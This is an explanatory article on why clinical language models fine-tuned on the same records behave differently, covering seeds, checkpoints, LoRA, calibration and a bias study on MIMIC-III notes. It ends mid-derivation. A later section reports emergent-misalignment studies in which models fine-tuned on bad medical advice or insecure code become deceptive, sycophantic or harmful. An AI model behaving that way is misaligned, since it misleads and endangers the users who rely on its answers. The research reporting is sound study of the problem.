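# Why clinical language models fine-tuned on the same data can behave differently, and how to measure it

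## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the points where chance enters

A clinical language model is a neural network that takes text from a patient's record and returns a prediction, for example the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train that network further on records with known outcomes. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, which is the saved set of the pre-trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

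Two models fine-tuned on the same records can have almost the same test score and still predict quite different risks for the same patient. Some of this difference comes from deliberate choices, mainly the choice of checkpoint. The rest comes from chance, because training uses random numbers at several points and different random numbers produce a different network.

### One admission note, from text to test score

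van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, set up a prediction task that later studies have reused. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Massachusetts hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Public admission notes are scarce, so they made their own. They took discharge summaries and kept only the sections a doctor would have on the patient's arrival, such as the chief complaint, the medical history and the physical exam. They also filtered for phrases like "patient deceased", which would give the answer away. This left 48,745 notes of about 400 words each, of which 5,136, or roughly one in ten, belonged to patients who died in hospital. They put 70% of the data into a training set, 10% into a validation set for tuning and 20% into a test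 set, and kept each patient within a single set.

The checkpoint exists before any of these notes are used. Many older clinical models are based on BERT, a 2018 model from Google. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) explains how BERT's pre-training works. The training program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks 15% of them. It hides most of the chosen tokens and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the originals. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words.

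The software splits each admission note in the training set into tokens and keeps the first 512, the most that BERT-type models of that period accept, so long notes lose their ends. (*BioClinical ModernBERT*, a 2025 successor, accepts up to 8,192.) Developers add a new output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a note into a risk between 0 and 1. The training program compares the risks for a small batch of notes, 20 in this study, with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with further batches until the validation results stop improving. The finished model then assigns a risk to every note in the test set, and the developers compute a score from those risks and the real outcomes.

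The usual score is AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, to predict death in hospital, and it scored 0.826. The model scored 0.840 with an extra round of pre-training on patient outcomes.

Newer models go through the same steps. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) fine-tuned eight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on admission notes prepared in the same way, and got AUROCs from 0.856 to 0.889. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the layer computes with *W* + *BA*.

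### What can differ between two models trained on identical records

A run is one complete training of a model. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, because the same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers.

| What can differ | Stage | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training corpus | Pre-training | Start from the same checkpoint |
| Vocabulary | Pre-training | Start from the same checkpoint |
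| Pre-training seed | Pre-training | Start from the same checkpoint |
| Starting values of the output layer or LoRA adapter | Fine-tuning | Use the same seed |
| Order of the examples | Fine-tuning | Use the same seed |
| Dropout | Fine-tuning | Use the same seed, or switch dropout off |
| Rounding in the hardware | Both | Use deterministic software on identical hardware |

Developers choose the corpus and vocabulary used in pre-training. *BioBERT* (2019) started with BERT's weights and continued pre-training on 4.5 billion words of biomedical abstracts and 13.5 billion words of full articles. It kept BERT's general-purpose vocabulary to reuse those weights. Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch on biomedical text, with a vocabulary derived from that text. As a result, BioBERT splits naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four fragments (na, lo, xon, e), while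 PubMedBERT keeps it as one word. Gu and colleagues add that continued pre-training may never fully undo a poor starting point, because neural network training can reach many different solutions.

A pre-training corpus can also contaminate the comparison if it includes test data. Van Aken and colleagues tested a checkpoint called DischargeBERT, whose pre-training text included all of their test notes. It scored highest on mortality prediction in their results, and they marked it as having an unfair advantage.

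The pre-training seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. A hospital that downloads a checkpoint gets the result of one seed and usually cannot tell how typical that result is. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises work that repeated the pre-training of text-generating models with several seeds. In that work, the course of training was broadly stable across seeds, but some runs were clear outliers.

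In fine-tuning, chance enters first through the new output layer. The checkpoint has no values for this layer, so the software fills it with small random numbers. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used a BERT model with 340 million weights, of which only 2,048 were in this layer. They used separate seeds for the layer's starting values and the order of the examples, and trained 2,100 models across four general language tasks. The two sources contributed about equally to the variation in scores between runs. So few weights can matter because the error signal reaches the rest of the network through the output layer, so their starting values affect the first updates to all the other weights.

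LoRA does not remove this source of chance. In the usual setup, *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the checkpoint. The first update changes only *B*, because the error signal for *A* is multiplied by *B* and is therefore zero. How *B* changes depends on the random values in *A*, so two runs with different seeds diverge at the first step. The reverse setup, with *B* random and *A* at zero, is also possible. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) compared the two in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* and found that the usual setup performs better on average, so the choice of setup can also make two teams' models differ.

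The order of the examples matters because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. If one note in ten is linked to a death and each batch has 20 notes, about one batch in eight contains no deaths, and the random seed determines when those batches occur. Dropout, which is meant to reduce overfitting, switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step (10% in the experiments of Dodge and colleagues). It is normally inactive once the model is in use.

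The last source is the hardware. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a training run can therefore repeat exactly on one machine but give different results on another model of processor.

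Training amplifies these tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs of one configuration, differing only in effects about as small as rounding, produce meaningfully different models. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, made their whole training system deterministic, so a run can be repeated exactly. However, the result is still no more typical of what other seeds would give.

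Fixing some of these sources while leaving the others to vary may do little to shrink the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes small language models pre-trained with only the starting weights varied, only the data order varied, or both. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training minimises) was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082 respectively. If the two sources had independent effects that added up, varying both should have given about 0.0105. These are rough estimates, with five models per condition, but they suggest that either source alone can produce most of the spread.

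### Randomness in a finished model's answers

The randomness described above enters before training ends. A chatbot adds more when it answers, because it picks each next token by a weighted draw, so it may word its answer to the same question differently each time even though its weights haven't changed. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise evaluators to put each case to the model several times and to fix the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. They call the problem "run-to-run variability", a phrase other authors use for differences between training runs.

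A model with an output layer that returns a risk makes no such random draw, so the same note gives the same number, apart from rounding differences. Rounding can also affect chatbots' answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) disputes the common assumption that zero temperature, a fixed seed and one request at a time guarantee identical answers.

To measure the effect of training alone, researchers remove random sampling from the model's output. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this by always taking the most probable next token, while the seed changed only the LoRA starting values and the order of the data. Any remaining differences between the models had to come from training, and asking one model the same question repeatedly would not have revealed them.

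### AUROC and calibration

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. In the notation of *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of deaths among heart failure patients,

AUROC = P( s(x⁺) > s(x⁻) ),

where *s* is the predicted score, *x*⁺ a patient who died and *x*⁻ a patient who survived. Only the order of the scores counts.

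Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will die. An example with five invented patients shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk | Halved risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | Survived | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | Died | 0.40 | 0.20 |
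| D | Survived | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | Survived | 0.10 | 0.05 |

There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. Patient A ranks above all three survivors and patient C above two of them, so the order is right in five pairs out of six, and the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every risk leaves the order as it was, and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the original risks add up to 2.0 expected deaths, which matches the two that occurred, and the halved risks add up to 1.0. If the ward reviews everyone with a risk above 0.30, the original model flags A, B and C. The halved one flags only A, and misses a patient who died. (Five patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice.)

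Clinical models with similar AUROCs can predict very different average risks. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) compared three models with AUROCs between 0.826 and 0.843 whose average predicted risk of death was about 0.12, 0.24 and 0.33. Retraining can also improve calibration without consistently raising AUROC. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* when they masked words in their training notes, such as "tomorrow", that gave away the plan to discharge the patient.

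The choice of training patients also matters. To save computation, K and colleagues kept only as many survivors as deaths. A model well calibrated to that balanced sample would assign a risk of 0.50 to patients whose actual risk, among all the admission notes, is about 0.11. This error would not show up in the model's AUROC.

### One trained model and the procedure that made it

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, the training data and the training method. A model trained with seed *s* would get a score *L*(*s*) on an unlimited supply of test patients. A claim about one trained model concerns a single *L*(*s*), whereas a claim about the procedure concerns θ, the average of *L*(*s*) over all possible seeds.

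A good test set can support the claim that a particular fine-tuned model has an AUROC of 0.84. But the claim that PubMedBERT is a better starting point than BioBERT is about procedures, and a single run of each gives it little support, even if the weights are published. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring, released weights from its fine-tuning experiments that reproduce every reported analysis exactly, but it ran each condition only once, so nobody can estimate the spread between runs. Its main finding still holds because the failure appeared in 100% of cases at every adapter size.

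Small effects are less likely to hold across seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes models that checked answers about images. With one seed, performance improved steadily as the training set grew, and one step of that improvement was statistically significant on the test set. The improvement disappeared after retraining with three new seeds. The significance test had accounted for chance in the selection of test items, but it could not account for chance in the seed, because every model in the comparison used the same one.

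The evidence needed depends on the decision. A hospital about to deploy one fixed set of weights needs evidence about those weights. If the vendor retrains on newer records, the same procedure produces a different model, and the old test results no longer apply to the one the hospital is using.

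## Clinical models trained on the same data from different checkpoints

*What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2022; preprint 2021) directly tests how much the checkpoint matters in a clinical setting. It compares three models that share the BERT architecture and were fine-tuned on the same MIMIC-III admission notes, but started from different checkpoints. The models' AUROCs were close, but their predictions changed in quite different ways when the researchers altered the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in the 9,829 test notes.

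### Three checkpoints with one architecture

Two of the checkpoints, BioBERT and PubMedBERT, learned from biomedical articles. The third, CORe (Clinical Outcome Representations), is a version of BioBERT that van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues pre-trained further on patient outcomes in 2021. Each example in this further training paired a passage of 30 to 50 tokens from the admission part of a document with another from a part that records the outcome. The model learned to predict whether both passages came from the same patient, which was true of half the pairs. The texts included 32,721 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, about 9,800 other clinical notes and transcriptions, 9,335 published case reports and about 4,100 texts from Wikipedia and US health websites.

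The 2022 study fine-tuned all three models with the same settings: batches of 20 notes, a learning rate of 0.00005, 10% dropout, and a rule to stop once the validation results had failed to improve 20 times. The models' two tasks were to predict death in hospital and to assign a probability to each of 1,266 diagnosis codes. The AUROC for the diagnosis task is an average over the codes.

| Task | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
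|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.8428 | 0.8404 | 0.8255 |
| Diagnoses at discharge | 0.8375 | 0.8354 | 0.8281 |

Models with close scores on one hospital's notes can differ more on notes from elsewhere. In 2021 van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues made three versions of CORe, one pre-trained on articles, one on patient notes and one on both. Their diagnosis AUROCs on MIMIC-III were 0.8346, 0.8341 and 0.8354. Without further training, the same models scored 0.8146, 0.8231 and 0.8115 on 1,118 notes from a different collection. The version pre-trained on both had the highest score on MIMIC-III but the lowest on the new notes, and the range between versions grew from 0.0013 to 0.0116. The new test covered only five diagnoses and a modest number of notes, so chance may explain much of this change.

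### How the researchers altered the notes

For each characteristic, van Aken and colleagues made several copies of the whole test set. Every patient is a woman in the "female" copy and a man in the "male" copy, and the rest of each note stays the same. A program changed the note's existing mention of the characteristic, added one if there was none, or left the note alone if it already fitted the group. The program used phrases from the training notes. For gender, it also changed the pronouns.

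The gender groups were female, male and transgender. The age test used every age from 18 to 89, plus the label that replaces ages of 90 and over in MIMIC-III. The ethnicity groups were White, African American, Hispanic and Asian, and another copy mentioned no ethnicity.

The researchers did not check the altered predictions against real outcomes, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient with a different gender or age. They also argued that the recorded diagnoses may carry the biases of past care. Instead, they averaged each model's predictions over all the notes in a copy and compared the averages. For test group *i*, the deviation is

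cᵢ = pᵢ − (sum of the other groups' averages) / N,

where pᵢ is the average prediction for group *i* and N is the number of other groups. A positive value means that the model predicts a higher risk for this group than for the others.

### Gender

The mortality predictions show how the formula works. The deviations in this table follow from the published averages.

| Gender in the note | PubMedBERT | Deviation | CORe | Deviation | BioBERT | Deviation |
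|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.335 | +0.0055 | 0.239 | +0.002 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| Male | 0.333 | +0.0025 | 0.245 | +0.011 | 0.121 | +0.003 |
| Transgender | 0.326 | −0.008 | 0.229 | −0.013 | 0.117 | −0.003 |

For example, the calculation for CORe and transgender patients is 0.229 − (0.239 + 0.245)/2 = −0.013. PubMedBERT assigned the highest risk to women, and the other two models assigned it to men.

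All three models predicted the lowest risk for transgender patients. Van Aken and colleagues think this is probably because the transgender patients in the training notes were relatively young. They warn that the pattern could harm older transgender patients, because doctors might underestimate their risk. However, the training set mentioned transgender patients only seven times, which is very little to learn from. The lower predictions could also come from inserting an unusual word into the note. Adding any ethnicity also lowered the average predicted risk in all three models. In BioBERT, it did so by 0.001 to 0.004, and the model's deviation for transgender patients is no larger than that. Inserting a medically neutral word as a control would help separate the two explanations.

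The study describes PubMedBERT as the model most sensitive to gender, which is true of the diagnosis predictions. When the note described the patient as transgender, PubMedBERT gave lower probabilities for most of the 24 most common diagnoses, with exceptions such as heart rhythm disorders and drug abuse. CORe's and BioBERT's predictions changed less. BioBERT's clearest change was a lower probability of urinary tract disorders in men, which makes medical sense.

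The models rank differently by sensitivity on mortality prediction. The gap in predicted risk between the highest and lowest groups was 0.016 for CORe, 0.009 for PubMedBERT and 0.004 for BioBERT, or about 7%, 3% and 3% of each model's average predicted risk. CORe was therefore the most sensitive model on mortality, while PubMedBERT was the most sensitive on diagnosis, even though the patients and the alterations were the same. A hospital that tested only the diagnosis models would learn little about which mortality model is most sensitive.

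The measured gender difference also depends on how many notes are tested. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues had already switched the gender in 20 random notes and found that CORe's predicted mortality was 5% higher for men on average. Over all 9,829 test notes, it was 2.5% higher, averaging 0.245 for men and 0.239 for women.

### Age

The mortality models differed most in how their predictions changed with age. BioBERT's average predicted risk of death hardly changed between ages 18 and 89, and rose only at the label for patients aged 90 and over. PubMedBERT predicted a high risk at every age, with a small rise after 60 and a steeper one at the over-90 label. CORe's predicted risk rose strongly with age and followed the death rates in the training notes most closely, including their irregular peaks and dips.

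BioBERT's AUROC was less than two percentage points below the others', even though its flat curve looks like a serious fault, since a doctor would expect the risk of death to rise with age. One likely reason is that the rest of a note contains many other signs of age, such as long-standing illnesses, medication lists and past operations, and a model can rank patients fairly well from these without using the stated number. The test changes only the stated age, so it measures only part of the effect of being old. Some altered notes also describe unlikely patients, such as an 18-year-old with the medical history of an 80-year-old.

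The diagnosis models responded similarly to age. All three predicted more acute kidney failure in older patients and more drug abuse in younger ones, though these trends were weaker than in the training data. They also shared a flaw, predicting a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74, apparently because they treat each age as a separate word and do not learn that the numbers are consecutive. CORe had earlier shown a related weakness when it failed to raise the predicted risk of death for patients with temperatures over 105°F.

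### Ethnicity

In PubMedBERT and CORe, average mortality predictions varied about half as much across ethnicities as across genders. In BioBERT, they varied by the same amount across both.

| Model | No mention | White | African American | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| CORe | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| BioBERT | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

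The direction of the difference in predicted risk between White and African American patients depends on the checkpoint. CORe predicted a higher risk for African American patients, BioBERT predicted a lower one, and PubMedBERT predicted the same risk for both groups. The differences are at most 0.004, and the study gives no margin of error for them.

Small average changes can also hide larger effects on individual patients. An average fall of 0.004 could mean that every patient's risk fell by 0.004, or that it fell by 0.04 for one patient in ten and did not change for the rest. It could even mean that risk rose a lot for some patients and fell slightly more for others. Readers cannot tell which from the published averages, but anyone who runs the test can find out by recording the change for each note.

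Van Aken and colleagues describe their diagnosis results inconsistently. In their results section, they report that mentioning African American ethnicity lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses in CORe and, to a lesser extent, in BioBERT. PubMedBERT responded strongly to ethnicity in general and gave African American patients higher probabilities of hypertension and drug abuse. In their discussion, however, they give lower diagnosis risk for African American patients as an example of PubMedBERT's behaviour. The results section is the better guide because it describes the measurements model by model. If it is correct, missed diagnoses are a concern mainly for CORe, while PubMedBERT may reproduce a stereotype about drug abuse.

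The study argues that a better score can hide worse behaviour. PubMedBERT supports this argument because it had the highest AUROC and the largest changes in its diagnosis predictions. But the pattern the researchers considered most likely to cause undertreatment was strongest in the model with the second-highest score.

### Average risk and the real death rate

The most striking numbers in these tables are the averages. The comparison below uses each model's average for notes that mention no ethnicity. In the full dataset, 10.5% of the notes belonged to patients who died. The researchers did not publish a separate rate for the test set, but the rate in a random fifth of the notes should be within about 0.6 percentage points of the full dataset's.

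| Model | Average predicted risk | Deaths implied in 9,829 notes | Ratio to about 1,036 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.333 | 3,273 | 3.2 |
| CORe | 0.243 | 2,388 | 2.3 |
| BioBERT | 0.120 | 1,179 | 1.1 |

All three models assessed the same patients, so the whole difference between their averages is a difference in calibration. If two models are well calibrated on a group of patients, their average predictions must both equal the death rate in that group, and so must equal each other. PubMedBERT's average is about 0.23 too high, CORe's about 0.14 and BioBERT's about 0.015. The model with the lowest AUROC thus came closest to the real death rate. (A correct average is only a first check. BioBERT could still overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones.)

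Developers can correct this kind of error without retraining, for instance by lowering every patient's log-odds by the same amount until the average prediction matches the death rate. This leaves the AUROC unchanged. They have to make the correction before anyone sets an alarm threshold, because a threshold of 0.30 would be below PubMedBERT's average uncorrected prediction.

Poor calibration also distorts the comparison of gender effects, because when a model overestimates every risk, its predictions can differ by larger absolute amounts. As a rough adjustment, scaling each model's predictions down to an average of 0.105 reduces the gaps between the highest and lowest gender groups to about 0.003 for PubMedBERT, 0.007 for CORe and 0.0035 for BioBERT. CORe remains the most sensitive to gender, but PubMedBERT drops from second place to about level with BioBERT.

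### Which AUROC gaps are larger than chance

The study gives the AUROCs without margins of error, but a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil provides an estimate. If *A* is the AUROC, *n*₁ the number of patients who died and *n*₀ the number who survived, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With about 1,036 deaths, 8,793 survivors and an AUROC of 0.84, the standard error is 0.008. Although the test set has nearly 10,000 notes, the precision depends mostly on the much smaller number of deaths.

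| Comparison | Gap in AUROC | Gap divided by 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT and CORe | 0.0024 | 0.3 |
| CORe and BioBERT | 0.0149 | 1.9 |
| PubMedBERT and BioBERT | 0.0173 | 2.2 |

Only the two gaps that involve BioBERT exceed the standard error of a single score, but a gap between two scores has its own standard error. If the errors in the two scores were independent, it would be about 0.011, and even the widest gap could be due to chance. However, the models are tested on the same patients, and a set of patients that is unusually easy to rank raises both scores. The errors are therefore correlated, which reduces the standard error of the gap. Assuming a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.005, and both gaps with BioBERT would be about three standard errors wide.

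The 0.0024 gap between PubMedBERT and CORe would amount to two standard errors only if the correlation between their scores were about 0.99, which is implausibly high. These mortality results therefore give no good reason to prefer PubMedBERT to CORe, although the two models' predictions differ in average level and in how they change with age. A developer with the predictions for each patient could estimate the correlation directly, for example by recalculating both scores on many random resamples of the test patients.

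This calculation covers only chance in the choice of test patients, not chance in training.

### What else differed between the three models

Van Aken and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour to pre-training, on the grounds that the models otherwise had the same architecture and fine-tuning data. But they report no repeated runs. Each model is the product of one fine-tuning run, and nobody can tell from three models how much of the difference would reappear with new seeds. (Later experiments separated the two causes by training several runs from each of several checkpoints.)

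The two versions of the paper also differ on how the models were made. According to the published version, the researchers fine-tuned all three with the same settings. In the preprint, van Aken and colleagues wrote that they reused the BioBERT and CORe models from the 2021 study and fine-tuned only PubMedBERT. The BioBERT and CORe scores match the 2021 scores to the last published digit on both tasks, which fits the preprint's account.

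If the researchers did reuse the models, the two in the diagnosis comparison also differ in their fine-tuning labels. Besides the diagnosis codes, the CORe model that scored 0.8354 in 2021 had to predict more detailed codes and the words that describe them. BioBERT scored 0.8281 without these extra labels. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues also tested the other combinations. With the extra labels, BioBERT scored 0.8317, which halves the gap with CORe from 0.0073 to 0.0037. The labels could also explain some of the difference in how the two models' diagnoses respond to gender and ethnicity.

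Although all three models were fine-tuned on the same data, CORe had learned from more of this hospital's records than the other two. Its extra pre-training used discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III training set, so it had already processed text about the later course of patients in the fine-tuning data. This advantage is legitimate because none of those summaries came from the test set, but it may help to explain why CORe's predictions followed the hospital's death rates by age so closely.

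These gaps don't change the central observation that three models with similar scores predicted very different risks for the same patients. It is still unclear why they did, or whether a second CORe or a second PubMedBERT would behave like the first.

### Newer models fine-tuned on the same medical advice

Evidence on newer and much larger models comes from chatbots that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on harmful advice. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can lead a model to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues made a widely used set of bad medical advice for such experiments and found the effect across model families and sizes. The experiments show what happens when many checkpoints receive identical fine-tuning data, although these models write answers instead of returning a risk, and no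 hospital would choose such training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on reckless medical advice. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another AI model score from 0 to 10 how well the completions fitted human values. All 12 models became significantly misaligned on this test, and the effect increased with the number of weights (a correlation of 0.90). They also tested truthfulness with questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, but only seven of the 12 models became less truthful.

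The same 12 models were also fine-tuned on insecure computer code, nearly all with two seeds. The code columns below give the difference in score between a model trained on secure code and one trained on insecure code. A positive number means the insecure code made the model more misaligned, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Checkpoint | Weights (billions) | Code, first seed | Code, second seed | Less truthful after medical advice |
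|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | No |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | No |
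| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | not available | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | No |

After training on the medical advice, all six models with 70 billion weights or more became less truthful, compared with one of the six smaller models. In the code results, three models became significantly misaligned with only one of the two seeds, so a team that ran Llama-3.1-70B once could have called it either safe or unsafe. Results from the two seeds differed by 0.6 points on average, while the models' averages ranged from about −1.0 to 3.7. The choice of checkpoint therefore mattered more than the seed, though the seed also had a considerable effect. Each medical result comes from a single run, so some might change if repeated.

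Other work suggests that model size matters within one family. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found in 2025 that medical fine-tuning made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, compared with 0 to 9% of Qwen3-8B's.

The largest comparison so far suggests the opposite about size. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same recipe and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored each change as (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 scores 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible rise. The models' average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from almost 0 to more than 0.5.

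| Checkpoint | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

These averages cover financial advice, code and other subjects besides medicine. They show no clear relationship with model size, and Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B.

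Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein included models of up to 671 billion weights, while the largest model here has 70 billion. For the code experiments, they acknowledge that the correlation with size depends on models above 200 billion. Their test sentences also cover safety and harm, which overlap with reckless medical advice, so part of the medical effect is what the models were taught. Domingues and colleagues removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. Incidental features of a dataset can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment that alternated harmful and safe financial advice. The safe answers turned out to be much longer than the harmful ones, so the researchers had to make a version with matched lengths.

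Checkpoints can also have similar overall results but behave differently, as the clinical models did with AUROC. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B had almost the same average shift, but sycophancy rose by 0.005 in the 4B model and 0.116 in the 12B model. Domingues and colleagues found the same thing with the short questionnaire that most studies of emergent misalignment use. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical questionnaire results, including pairs trained on different data, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Each combination of model and dataset was trained with a single seed, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

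The checkpoints in these experiments differ in more ways than those in the BERT study, because the newer models vary in architecture, size and later safety training as well as in pre-training text. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, showed a near-zero shift. Domingues and colleagues point out that 48 of its 64 layers use an unusual design, and that their LoRA adapter left a central part of those layers unchanged. The near-zero shift may therefore mean that the same recipe altered this model less than the others, rather than that its good behaviour is unusually robust.

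*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a fine-tuned model inherits some of its behaviour. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the study recorded a model's internal activity as it processed each test question. These recordings alone predicted 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rest must come from other sources, including the fine-tuning data and chance. Because the study compared questions within a model, it does not show what share of the variation between checkpoints is inherited.

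The checkpoint can also affect how well a repair works. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two similarly sized models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, on the same bad medical advice, with five seeds each. They then trained both further on 2,000 examples of correct medical advice. Qwen's misalignment returned almost to its level before the bad advice, while Seed-OSS recovered less fully. Training each model to recognise its own writing was the least effective of four repairs for Qwen, but for Seed-OSS it worked better than training on general-knowledge questions. A developer who switches to a new checkpoint therefore has to test the repair again, even if the fine-tuning data stay the same.

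## Why the training data do not settle how a model behaves

Van Aken and colleagues' three models had similar AUROCs, yet their average predicted risks of death ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. This can happen because developers select a model by its error on one collection of notes, and many different models can have the same error on those notes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification.

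### What underspecification means

Training picks a predictor *f* from the set of all functions that the network can represent. It looks for a low expected error on the training distribution P,

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)],

where X is an input such as an admission note, Y is the outcome and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Developers then check the result on test notes from the same distribution. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same R(*f*). The test score cannot separate these predictors, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one a hospital gets. This becomes a problem when the predictors behave differently on patients unlike those in the test set.

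D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar fault in which relying on a misleading feature improves a model's score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. The ink improved predictions on the training images, so any model with the best possible score had to use it, and retraining would not have helped. In an underspecified problem, a sound model can also have the best score, but training may produce a flawed one instead. Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two faults apart. If the bad behaviour appears in every run, the data probably favour it, and if it varies between runs, the data do not determine it.

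### A model with two features

Suppose a model looks at only two features of a note. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the note mentions septic shock, and *x*₂ be 1 if it mentions norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. In the training notes, the two always occur together or not at all. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has to output 1 when both are present. (When both are absent, it outputs 0 whatever the weights are.) The error on a note with both features is

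L = ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)²,

and its gradient is the same for both weights:

∂L/∂*w*₁ = ∂L/∂*w*₂ = *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1.

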